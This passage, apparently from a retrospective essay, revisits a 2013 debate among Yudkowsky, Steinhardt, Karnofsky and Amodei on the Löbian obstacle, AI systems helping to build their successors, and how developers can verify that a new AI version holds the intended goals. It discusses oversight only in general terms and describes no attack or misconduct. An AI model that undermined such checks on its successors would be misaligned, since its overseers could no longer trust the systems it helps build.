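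Steinhardt's doubt about the last question in the table has held up worst. AI companies now report that their systems do a growing share of AI research, so AI is helping to build its successors, as Yudkowsky expected. These systems write code and run experiments that lead to a newly trained network, and people still decide what to train and release. No system has had to prove that its successor is trustworthy, so the Löbian obstacle has not delayed anyone, as the sceptical readers of 2013 expected and Yudkowsky himself had thought probable.

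The broader question behind the obstacle is still open, and it has become more practical. If an AI does most of the work on the next version, its developers need some reason to believe that the new version has the goals they intended. They now rely mainly on tests, and Yudkowsky's objection to tests was about systems more capable than any yet built. Researchers can also now try Karnofsky's suggestion, since AI can do some of the research into making AI safe. Whether that makes the earlier theory moot depends on whether people can check the AI's answers, a question Amodei and Yudkowsky left unresolved in 2013.
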